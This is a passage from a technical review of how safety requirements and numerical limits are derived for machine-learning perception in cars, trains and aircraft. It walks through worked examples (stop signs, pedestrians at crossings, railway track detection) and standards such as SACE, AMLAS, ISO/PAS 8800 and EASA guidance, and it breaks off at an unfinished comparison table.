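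The car can tolerate this only if later software filters the detections. Hawkins's design includes a database that tracks objects over time, and he mentions comparing detections with the car's GPS position. If the car reacted only after five detections in a row, and false detections were independent, it would react to a false stop sign about once in 93,000 hours. But false detections can also occur in runs, as with the airport signs. Twelve advertising boards per hour, each mistaken for a stop sign for three seconds, also amount to 1% of frames, and the car would brake for all twelve. The limit is therefore adequate only with a particular filter and a particular pattern of errors, neither of which is specified in the requirement.

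#### From the component to the model and its data

Hawkins combines the three limits into one number for developers to test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score summarises how many real signs a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct. A report counts as correct if the box the detector draws overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

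Hawkins describes the score as a trade-off between the three limits and says that developers must justify the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 would be hard to justify. A detector that makes no false reports but only ever finds 90% of signs would score 0.90, even though it misses twice as many signs as the 95% limit allows.

The position limit does not translate well into overlap either. Suppose the car judges the distance to a sign from the size of its bounding box. At 80 metres, a distance error of 1.2 metres changes the box's width and height by only 1.5%, so the predicted and true boxes would have to overlap by about 97%. At an overlap of 50%, a common threshold for a correct detection, the car could place the sign 33 metres too far away. For sideways errors, the overlap score is stricter than the requirement, because an error of 1.2 metres leaves no overlap for a sign 75 centimetres wide.

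For robustness, the model has to reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data requirements follow from this list and from the planned use:

- The images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera.
- They show only signs found on UK roads.
- Every box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
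- Every type of sign appears equally often.
- The data represent every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The last requirement is hard to meet because the list has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The German data set in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would require 74,304. Some combinations are not viable, but most of the others would still have few images or none. Hawkins reports too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones. To meet the requirement for equal numbers, the developers merged the rare warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife into one class.

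The data requirements describe what the data must include, but do not specify how much of it a model needs to reach the limit. None of them contains a number that depends on the 95% or the 0.90.

The example ends with a test in fog, which is particularly hard for the car's camera. In a plot that Paterson and colleagues call illustrative, the chosen model stays above 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on an artificial scale. Engineers would still have to find out how much real fog 0.5 represents, and whether a competent driver could see a stop sign through it.

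### The pedestrian study of 2020

The stop-sign limits closely resemble those in an earlier study by researchers from Bosch and York, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). The study starts from the rule that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operating domain is UK roads in daylight, with a top speed of 60 km/h in town, and the study assumes that people cross only at crossings. From 50 metres away, the detector has to identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it has to place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. Pai cites the study as an example of requirements that come with reasons for the chosen measures and values.

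The reasons given for these limits vary in quality. Gauerhof and colleagues give 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by 20 km/h each second. But at that rate it stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The limit is still usable, because the extra 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react. Alternatively, the car could use the full 50 metres to brake half as hard, at 2.8 m/s², which passengers would find more comfortable.

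Gauerhof and colleagues give no calculation for the limit of one missed frame in five. They argue that the onboard computer may be too slow to find everyone in every frame, and that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. This argument depends on the camera's rate of 30 frames per second, at which five frames last a sixth of a second. SMIRK, the emergency brake described earlier, also allows one miss in five frames, but it runs at ten frames per second. Five frames then last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres.

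The 50-centimetre limit is also a judgement, but it leads to a clear requirement on the data. If a labeller's box cuts off an arm, a detection can appear to be within 50 centimetres when it is not. Every box therefore has to contain the whole person, and may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For someone half a metre wide, that is five centimetres, which is small enough for a 50-centimetre limit, whereas the labelling tolerance in the stop-sign example was too large for the limit it supported.

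Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public set of driving videos, and a detector trained on it against their requirements. The data did not meet several of the requirements. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, nobody was running, and the videos showed no pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights. The detector's average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures average over several detector settings, from few false alarms to many, so they are not directly comparable with the limit of one missed frame in five. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test that limit because they had no software to follow a person from frame to frame.

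The comparison still shows a practical benefit of writing criteria first. A developer who sought only the best score on JAAD would have had no reason to notice the missing pelican crossings. Gauerhof's dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, adds that the best available method may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the requirements.

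The study does not specify how often the car may fail to stop, so its limits cannot be traced to a tolerated level of harm. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues try to make this connection. They use a model of collision severity to derive numerical requirements for perception from the acceptance criterion.

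### Which numbers are calculated

In the table, "judged" includes numbers for which the publication gives reasons but no arithmetic.

| Chain | Link | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Vehicle fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour | Taken from a source |
| | Perception gets 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | Taken from a source, division not shown |
| | Error of at most 0.66 m for 143 frames | Calculated, working not shown |
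| | Errors grow by 5% per frame | Judged |
| | Accuracy of 0.973 | Calculated from the 5% |
| | Accuracy of 0.889 | Judged |
| | Recall of 0.910, precision of 0.995 | Calculated from the 0.973, working incomplete |
| | Mean squared error below 0.66 | Judged, number copied from the 0.66 m |
| Stop signs | Acceptable misses per 1,000 miles | Judged, no number given |
| | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 m | Judged |
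| | False detection in under 1% of frames | Judged |
| | Position within 1.2 m | Judged |
| | Mean average precision of 0.90 | Judged |
| | Types of sign in the data | Taken from UK traffic regulations |
| | Weather, light and damage in the data | Judged |
| Pedestrians | Car stops if someone is crossing | Judged, no failure rate given |
| | Detection from 50 m | Calculated, but the stated braking gives 25 m |
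| | At most one miss in five frames | Judged |
| | Position within 50 cm | Judged |
| | Boxes at most 10% too large | Judged |

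## Deriving criteria from the known weaknesses of learned models

The derivations so far start from an accident and work back to the model. Engineers can also start from the model, because developers already know many ways learned functions go wrong. For example, a network may learn from wrong labels or fail in snow. Each weakness can become a criterion, even if nobody has yet calculated an acceptable failure rate for the model.

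### Four goals for a neural network

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, took this route in 2003. Companies then used neural networks in medicine, industry and defence only to give advice, because nobody had made a convincing argument that they were safe enough to do more. Kurd and Kelly begin with one top-level goal, that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. They divide it into four:

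- The network performs the intended function, or at least a part of it whose hazards engineers can identify and control.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so it does not forget correct answers while learning new ones.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

Kurd and Kelly define "acceptably safe" as meeting these four criteria, so a network that meets them all is acceptably safe by definition. They do not derive the criteria from possible accidents. Because the criteria should apply to most types of network, they don't specify a vehicle, measure or limit. Developers have to supply all three before they can test anything.

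Developers now largely achieve repeatability by not letting the network learn after release, a restriction that Kurd and Kelly already considered. The problem returns with every software update, since a retrained network may miss a pedestrian that the old one found. Ensuring that a network performs its intended function has proved much harder. Kurd and Kelly did not think tests alone could establish this, and wanted engineers to work out what a network does from its individual neurons and weights. Engineers mostly cannot do this with today's large networks, and later authors list that inability as a separate weakness.

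### From nine concerns to fourteen

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), from the car-parts supplier Bosch, describes the weaknesses in more technical detail and calls each one a safety concern. Some concerns cause errors directly, while others make it hard to judge whether the model is safe. Another Bosch team, with some of the same people, revised the list after feedback from engineers and expanded it from nine concerns to fourteen in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024).

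| List of 2020 | List of 2024 |
|---|---|
| The data are a poor approximation of the real world | Nobody can fully specify the operating domain |
| | The data do not cover the operating domain |
| | The data are biased |
| | The data differ from what the vehicle's sensors record |
| The world changes over time | Unchanged |
| The network's behaviour is incomprehensible | Unchanged |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | Unchanged |
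| The network's confidence is unreliable | Extended to all ways of estimating uncertainty |
| The network is brittle | Unchanged |
| Test data overlap with training data | Unchanged |
| The network depends on the quality of labels | Unchanged |
| Performance measures ignore safety | Extended to the choice of test sets |
| | New: choices made in training have side effects |
| | New: intention, specification and finished network differ |

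Splitting the first concern into four is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Suppose a team records every street in a city, in all weather, but with a different camera from the car's. The data cover the operating domain well but do not match the car's sensor, and recording more with that camera will not fix the mismatch.

A brittle network changes its answer when an image is altered in a way that should not matter. In an example that Abrecht and colleagues cite, a network classified a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over the picture. A network can also fail because the world has changed since its training data was collected. Electric scooters are missing from many older data sets, so a detector trained on them will generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, although the riders move much faster.

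Many safeguards depend on a network's confidence estimates, so it matters if those estimates are unreliable. A car can give more weight to its radar, or hand over to the driver, when the camera network's confidence is low. But networks tend to be overconfident, and Willers and colleagues cite a proof that a common type can give answers with near-total confidence on images unlike anything in its training data. The relevance-weighted scores described earlier are meant to address the concern about performance measures.

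Training choices, the new concern, include how heavily developers penalise each kind of error. A standard penalty treats mistaking a person for road the same as mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can change the penalties or add more rare cases, but the network may then perform worse on common cases. The last concern arises because training data and penalties never fully determine what a network learns, so two networks with the same test score can fail on different images.

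### Requirements for a train's track detector

A list of concerns does not tell a developer when a concern is under control. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a method that leads from such a list to requirements with a yes-or-no answer. They try it on a driverless regional train, and specifically on a model that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. The method has four steps:

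1. Experts in AI, safety and railways select the relevant concerns from a published list. For example, they drop the concern about synthetic data if the project uses none.
2. They break each concern down into goals specific enough to measure. Robustness in general is too broad, but robustness to dust on the lens is not.
3. For each goal they write one or more verifiable requirements, often with a threshold.
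4. Developers apply the measures at the stage where the problem arises, such as data collection. If the model or data fail a requirement, they correct the fault and measure again.

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns that they consider especially critical for the train.

| Concern | Verifiable requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Labelling follows quality guidelines | |
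| | Labellers pass a test on the guidelines | |
| | Inspectors review more than *x*% of the labels | *x* |
| | Wrong labels change the model's score by at most *ε* | *ε* |
| | Developers remove or recheck images whose estimated label accuracy is below *v* | *v* |
| Synthetic data | Scores on real and synthetic images differ by at most *ε* | *ε* |
| | The network's internal responses to them differ by at most *ε* | *ε* |
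| Lack of robustness | Experts approve an argument that deliberate attacks are not relevant | |
| | The score is at least *v* in each listed condition | One *v* per condition |
| | The score is at least *v* on images designed to reveal unknown weaknesses | *v* |

(Each *ε* and *v* stands for a separate number.)

#### Labels

The labelling guidelines matter because one labeller may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. The tops of two rails, each about 7 centimetres wide, make up 9% of a track 1.6 metres across. If the score is the overlap between the two markings, calculated as for the stop-sign boxes, a model that perfectly learned one rule would score about 0.09 on a test labelled using the other. Random labelling errors harm a model much less than a systematic difference like this, because networks can learn well despite them.

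To measure how much labelling errors harm a model, Schnitzer and colleagues propose training it twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately corrupted ones, and comparing the two versions on accurately labelled images. This measures how sensitive the model is to one kind of labelling error, but not how many such errors the real data contain.

The requirement to review *x*% of labels should answer that question, but a percentage is a poor way to specify the review. Suppose inspectors check a random 10% of labels and find no mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that the data set contains no more than about 28 wrong labels, whatever its size. That is 1.4% of a set of 2,000 images but only 0.014% of a set of 200,000. The published requirement also does not limit how many mistakes the inspectors may find. A limit on the share of wrong labels, with a stated confidence, would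 be more useful.

#### Synthetic data

Railways have few real images of accidents, so developers generate synthetic ones. If the model scores about the same on real and synthetic images, the synthetic ones may be a fair substitute. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this test insufficient because the result depends heavily on which images the developers compare. They also compare how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to each kind. If the response patterns differ too much, the synthetic images are questionable even when the scores agree.

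Both requirements concern differences, so a model that performs equally badly on real and synthetic images would pass. They support conclusions drawn from synthetic tests, but developers still need a separate limit on the model's errors.

#### Robustness

The team lists six kinds of disturbance: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometric changes to the image. Real images of every condition are scarce, so the team alters existing ones, for instance by lowering the contrast. Because the altered images are partly synthetic, the developers have to justify using them in place of real ones. They also search for further images on which the model fails, to look for conditions missing from the list.

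They exclude deliberate attacks because the train's risk analysis rated them very unlikely and researchers disagree about the value of testing for them. Outsiders should want to see this argument in full. In the security analysis of a car's camera described earlier, Pavlitska and colleagues gave manipulated input a high rating.

#### The missing numbers

Seven of the ten requirements contain a symbol in place of a number. With one limit for each of the six kinds of disturbance, experts have to choose at least twelve numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues ask them to consider how likely and how severe each disturbance is, but leave the procedure for turning the answers into a limit to future research. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

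The score that Schnitzer and colleagues chose shows how a performance measure can ignore safety, a concern that the case study does not cover. Suppose the camera looks along a straight, level track that it can see from 10 metres ahead. Distant track looks narrower and shorter, so everything beyond 100 metres takes up only 1% of the track's pixels. A detector that missed only that section would still score 0.99. But a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs nearly 390 metres to stop, so the missed section matters most. Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their example measures are sufficient.

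### Using human vision to set a limit

For robustness, researchers can replace one of the symbols with a measured number. Salay and Czarnecki's partial specification, described in the first section, requires a detector to give the same answer after someone adds snow to an image, but it does not specify how much snow. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at the point where people start to make more mistakes.

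The effects of an image filter must first be measured on a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening an already bright one hides it. The scale comes from a formula that estimates how much visual information a person loses, from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (nothing left).

About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight disturbances, including frost, blur and noise, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images. Hu and colleagues sorted the results by visual loss and looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on unaltered images. For frost, that level was 0.84. The resulting criterion requires the model to be at least as accurate on images with a loss of up to 0.84 as on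 unaltered images.

A second criterion requires the model to keep its original answer, right or wrong, as consistently after larger changes as after very slight ones. For frost, the criterion applies up to a loss of 0.91. Developers can test it without labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the result.

None of the 13 published models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. With frost within the human limit, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.57% to 99.07%, but its error rate more than doubled, from 0.43% to 0.93%.

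This limit is better justified than most of the numbers in the stop-sign and pedestrian examples, since anyone can repeat the experiment. But the limit still depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. A larger experiment would detect a smaller drop in human accuracy and so set a lower limit, making the requirement easier to meet. A driver also watches the road for longer than a fifth of a second and would probably tolerate more frost. The limits also apply only to images similar to those tested. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test with small, low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

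The criterion is also relative to the model's own performance, so a detector that misses 30% of cars in clear images can still meet it while missing 30% in frost. It does not apply to conditions in which people cannot see either, such as thick fog. A competent driver slows down in thick fog, and a requirement on the whole vehicle has to cover that.

#### Later comparisons with people

Hu and colleagues tested only whether an image shows a car, but an automated vehicle also has to locate the objects around it. *Decompovision*, a 2023 follow-up, splits such complex tasks into simpler ones and uses data on human performance to set requirements for each.

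*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 disturbances and 7,718 participants, who chose between 16 categories. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range from a clear image to an unrecognisable one, and the gap was widest for blur. A standard benchmark had understated this gap because it uses only five strengths of each disturbance, which covered a third of the range for motion blur.

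The study also found that people responded almost identically to four types of noise, and the same was true of five types of blur. One experiment can therefore cover each group, which would reduce the number of human experiments from 14 to seven. Developers still have to test the network on every type, because networks responded differently to types of noise that affected people in the same way.

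More recent results suggest that human performance is a less demanding standard than it seemed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six highly artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as covering the picture with stickers or rebuilding it from tiny photographs. It compared 19 people in a laboratory with 58 vision models. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, even though people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. This does not reverse the 2024 result, because the distortions and models were different. "As good as a person" seems to be a strict limit for some disturbances but not for others.

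The models and the people also made different mistakes. If a person and a model each recognise 90% of images, and their errors overlap only by chance, the model misses a tenth of the images that the person recognises. Such a model can meet a limit on average accuracy and still violate the principle that a system should see whatever a person can.

Li and colleagues also show how developers could pass a robustness test without making a model more robust in general. They trained one model on the exact distortions in the test, and its accuracy on the sticker images rose from 25% to 67%. They did this only to check that the task was solvable, and they think the model probably relied on features that people would not use. A developer who knows which disturbances a criterion lists can also train a model on them, so some of the test conditions should stay secret.

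### What the concerns add to a failure budget

The test that checks a failure budget may be wrong. Pai's airport-sign detector passes its test if it misses no more than 10% of the images, and it exceeds its budget if its true miss rate is 12.4% or higher. Suppose 30% of the test images show signs that were also in the training data, and the network misses 1% of these and 13.5% of the new ones. Its measured miss rate is 9.75%, so it passes, but its miss rate on new signs will put it over budget in service. Collecting more images in the same way would not reveal the problem. A developer who works through the list of concerns has to check for this overlap, wrong labels and an unsuitable camera.

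The list also leads developers to consider what happens after release. A budget calculated for today's traffic may not hold next year if, for example, more scooters are on the road, so someone has to check whether the operating domain has changed.

However, nobody can show that a list of concerns is complete. The Bosch list gained two entries in four years, one of which covers the training process, which the first version had treated as a black box. Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception networks and note that cars driven by a single end-to-end network raise further challenges. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown into goals can also lose something. Even if a search finds no unknown weaknesses, it may have missed some.

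Meeting every requirement would not make the train safe either. Schnitzer and colleagues state that their method does not estimate the probability of harm. They aim to demonstrate the "absence" of each concern, but several concerns cannot be eliminated, because labels are never perfect and no data set covers an open road or railway completely. Developers can only show that a weakness is small enough, and they have to know what harm it could cause to decide what is small enough.

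### Where the two routes meet

Abrecht and colleagues describe a chain from a concern to harm, based on ISO 21448. The concern causes a weakness in the network. A particular condition triggers the weakness, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. For example, the training data contain no stop signs of a certain design. When the car encounters one, the network does not recognise it, and the car drives into the junction without stopping. If the network instead mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the error does no harm.

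Hazard analysis traces the same chain backwards, from the dangerous behaviour to the wrong output. It gives the limit on how often that output may occur, while the concerns give the conditions in which developers should expect it.

The table below illustrates this with Pai's budget of one missed sign in 5,000. The conditions, their frequencies and the limits are invented. The last column gives the number of independent encounters that developers need to test without a miss to have 95% confidence in each limit.

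| Condition | Share of encounters | Permitted misses | Part of the budget used | Test encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1 in 20,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Night | 15% | 3 in 10,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| Rain | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| Dirty lens | 1% | 1 in 200 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 |
| Conditions not on the list | Unknown | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Total | 100% | 1 in 5,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 73,600 |

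The permitted misses replace the symbols in the train's robustness requirements. Engineers still have to judge how to divide the budget, but anyone can check that the parts add up to what the aircraft can tolerate. An experiment like that of Hu and colleagues could show how much rain or dirt each limit has to cover. Wrong labels and overlapping data get no share of the budget because they affect how far developers can trust the test results, so developers have to settle the requirements for labels and data overlap before they use those results.

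Separate limits require more testing. A single test of the whole budget needs about 15,000 encounters in a realistic mix of conditions, roughly a fifth as many as the four separate tests, but its result holds only for that mix.

The row for unlisted conditions reserves only a small allowance for conditions missing from the list. If the component missed every sign in one such condition, that condition would use up the whole allowance by occurring in one encounter out of 40,000. A test of 15,000 realistic encounters would probably not include it, so the airline would have to keep looking for such conditions in service.

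## Published procedures and standards for deriving criteria

Universities, standards bodies and regulators have published procedures for deriving requirements on a system's learned parts from the risks of the whole system. All of these procedures need a tolerable level of risk as a starting point, and most leave the developer to set the limit that the model must meet.

### SACE: from the whole system to its parts

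The University of York publishes two procedures that fit together. SACE starts with the concept for an autonomous system and ends with requirements on its subsystems. AMLAS takes over wherever a component uses machine learning. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

1. Describe what the system does on its own, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet there.
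2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a "safe operating concept", which sets out how the system must behave.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design at each level.
6. Look for dangerous failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Show that the system stays safe when it leaves its operating domain.
8. Verify the system.

The 2026 version mainly changes the last stage. The stages that produce requirements have hardly changed since 2022.

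In the second stage, engineers go through each decision the system makes and consider each combination of what is really there, what the system has detected and what it could do next. For example, if a car enters a roundabout when a cyclist is there, it may hit her. If there is no cyclist but the car has detected one and stops, the car behind may run into it. Engineers can rate the severity of each outcome, but they do not have to estimate how often it would happen at this stage.

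The first criteria appear in the safe operating concept, and the examples show how much they can differ:

- A car keeps enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes.
- An excavator never exceeds its maximum tilting angle.
- The alarms of an insulin pump do not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive-care nurses.

Engineers can calculate the first limit. Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, the rear car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of 30 metres, or 43 metres if it brakes at only 5 m/s². Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to document and validate such assumptions. The second example has a clear limit but allows no failures, which nobody can demonstrate by testing. The third has no measure. None of the three includes a rate at which the system may violate the requirement,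 so an engineer could not derive a failure budget from them.

That number would have to come from the definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as an input and leaves to other guidance because people disagree about what it should be. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

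Engineers can write the safe operating concept before they design anything, because it covers only behaviour that is visible from outside. The later requirements depend on the design. For example, engineers must decide to use both a camera and a radar before they can write requirements for them. If they buy a sensor that cannot meet its requirement, they may add another component and relax the sensor's requirement, as long as they can still trace the relaxed requirement to the safe operating concept.

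### AMLAS: from a component to its model and data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a process with six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It labels each document with a letter. The first stage starts from the system's safety requirements (A), operating environment (B) and architecture (C), and the role of the learned component (D).

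Document A has to include the tolerable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from an existing system's performance, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. The first two stages then produce the following documents, with the guidance's example of pedestrians at a crossing.

| Document | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| E: requirements on the component | What the component must do, with no mention of machine learning or a metric | From 50 m away, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position |
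| H: requirements on the model | Limits on performance and robustness | Position within 5 pixels, accuracy of at least 0.93, in all expected light and for any pose |
| J: validation results | Evidence that H preserves the intent of E | Not given |
| K: requirements argument | A completed template (I) which argues that H is valid and that the model satisfies it | Not given |

Engineers first set numerical criteria for the model when they derive document H from document E, which would apply equally to a hand-written program. For H, they have to choose metrics that matter for safety, so a general accuracy score is not enough. For instance, mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 70 mph sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

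AMLAS does not explain how to calculate the limits in H. The 5 pixels and the 0.93 only illustrate the format. A limit in pixels also corresponds to a different physical error at each distance. If one pixel covers 5 centimetres at 50 metres, five pixels cover 25 centimetres there but only 5 centimetres at 10 metres. Engineers who start from a tolerable error in centimetres therefore need to know which camera will be used before they can convert that error to pixels.

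According to guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, domain experts and developers will probably have to set the numerical criteria together, over several rounds. In the past, a driver or doctor interpreted "safe enough" while doing the job. A doctor, for example, decides how suspicious a shadow on an X-ray has to look before she orders more tests. With a learned component, somebody has to set that threshold during design. For cancer screening, the guidance recommends considering how well human experts perform and how closely a doctor checks the result.

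Document J offers the best chance of finding a badly chosen limit early. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them. The simulation does not need a trained model, because engineers can program an artificial detector that only just meets the limit and run it through the planned scenarios. They should also give it the most dangerous pattern of errors that the wording allows, such as never recognising one pedestrian in 15. AMLAS does not specify how many scenarios to simulate or which results are acceptable, so engineers again need the tolerable level of risk from document A.

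The AMLAS safety case assumes that document E is correct. Engineers have to prove this in the safety case for the whole system, which SACE covers.

In the third stage, developers write data requirements (L) under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They also write a report (M) explaining why data with these properties should be enough to train a model that meets H. Label accuracy can determine whether a model passes. In a study cited in the guidance, three eye specialists labelled images first by majority vote and later by discussing them until they agreed. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 6% to 4.2%, enough for the model to meet a 5% limit.

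AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, which includes most of the detectors described so far. It does not directly apply to models that learn by trial and reward, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for them.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional kind of standard. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to those standards, so developers need the results of that analysis before they can use the PAS.

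Abbaspour and colleagues list the inputs that the specification recommends for deriving requirements on an AI system:

- what the function is supposed to do
- the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI system
- a definition of its input space
- the properties it should have, such as robustness
- safety analyses of the system
- weaknesses that have shown up in operation

The last input becomes available only once vehicles are on the road, so under the specification, developers revise the requirements throughout the system's life.

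Requirements tracing follows the structure of ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers break down the requirements on a vehicle function, assign them to systems, and then assign some of them to the AI system. Engineers also have to pass information back up, because they may have to change the safeguards around the model if it cannot meet its requirement.

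The input space is the range of inputs that the AI system has to handle. The specification has a subsection on refining the definition of this space, because a description of the roads and weather is usually too coarse for a model. For example, an operating domain may include rain, but a camera model also has to handle drops on the lens, spray from lorries and headlights reflected in a wet road. Developers can make each of these a condition in a safety criterion, or may find that it is missing from their data.

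The subsection on metrics and thresholds takes up about one of the specification's 172 pages, and an annex lists typical performance metrics. Developers have to choose the limits and defend them in an assurance argument, which is much the same as a safety case. In the stop-sign example that BSI published for the specification, nearly all the numbers used to set and defend the limits are judgements.

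Finding a limit is even harder for functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, which covers functions that have to understand their surroundings through sensors. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance is outside that scope, and so is the learned estimate of a battery's charge in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. Developers of such functions have only ISO 26262 to start from, which gives software an integrity level but no error rate.

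ISO lists the 2024 edition as "to be revised". It also considered a Part 2, titled "General requirements", but abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026. The proposed scope was word for word the same as the existing specification's, so the plan was probably to reorganise the material rather than cover a new subject.

The German standards body DIN lists two newer projects that come closer to providing the missing numbers, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Both began on 2 June 2026 and will be technical reports, which can contain explanations and recommendations but not requirements.

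### Aviation

Aircraft developers have a better starting point because regulators publish the failure rates they accept. Pai shows how to derive a limit for a model from such a rate. The rules for the model itself are unfinished.

The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. Where the guidance calls for failure probabilities, the applicant calculates the limit on the model from the aviation target. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue, which it says adds reinforcement learning and rule-based "symbolic" AI and explores Level 3, or advanced automation.

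EASA is also turning the guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

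Manufacturers and regulators have been writing a more detailed standard since 2019 in a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for comment in August 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "process standard", which suggests that it mainly covers how developers should work rather than what error rate they must reach.

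SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December as the new target. The committee plans to publish supporting information and use cases in June 2027. Developers who want to see how the standard applies to a real system will probably have to wait for those.

### Guidance for any industry

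ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in safety functions in general. It classifies applications by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on what the AI does, for instance whether it performs the safety function or only supports it. The technology class depends on whether existing safety standards are enough. They are enough for Class I, while Class II has gaps that developers can find additional methods to close. No adequate methods are known for Class III.

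A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in Class I, but a pedestrian detector would not. The classes help a developer decide which methods to use, but they do not specify an error rate for the detector. ISO and IEC have since started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report.

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. It requires developers to write a safety case and gives them long lists of points to consider. They must also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold when the product is in use. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark, so developers choose the indicators and their limits.

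The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, has a similar list of objectives. One is that "acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined". In SCSC (2022), the club acknowledges that it uses words such as "appropriate" so that the objectives apply widely, and it expects users to justify their interpretations. At that time, it did not consider the objectives "proven through use". It published a later version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024.

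The table compares the main texts. "Developer" includes the experts whom the developer consults.

| Text | Where the tolerable risk comes from | What comes out | Who sets the limit on the model | Before design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
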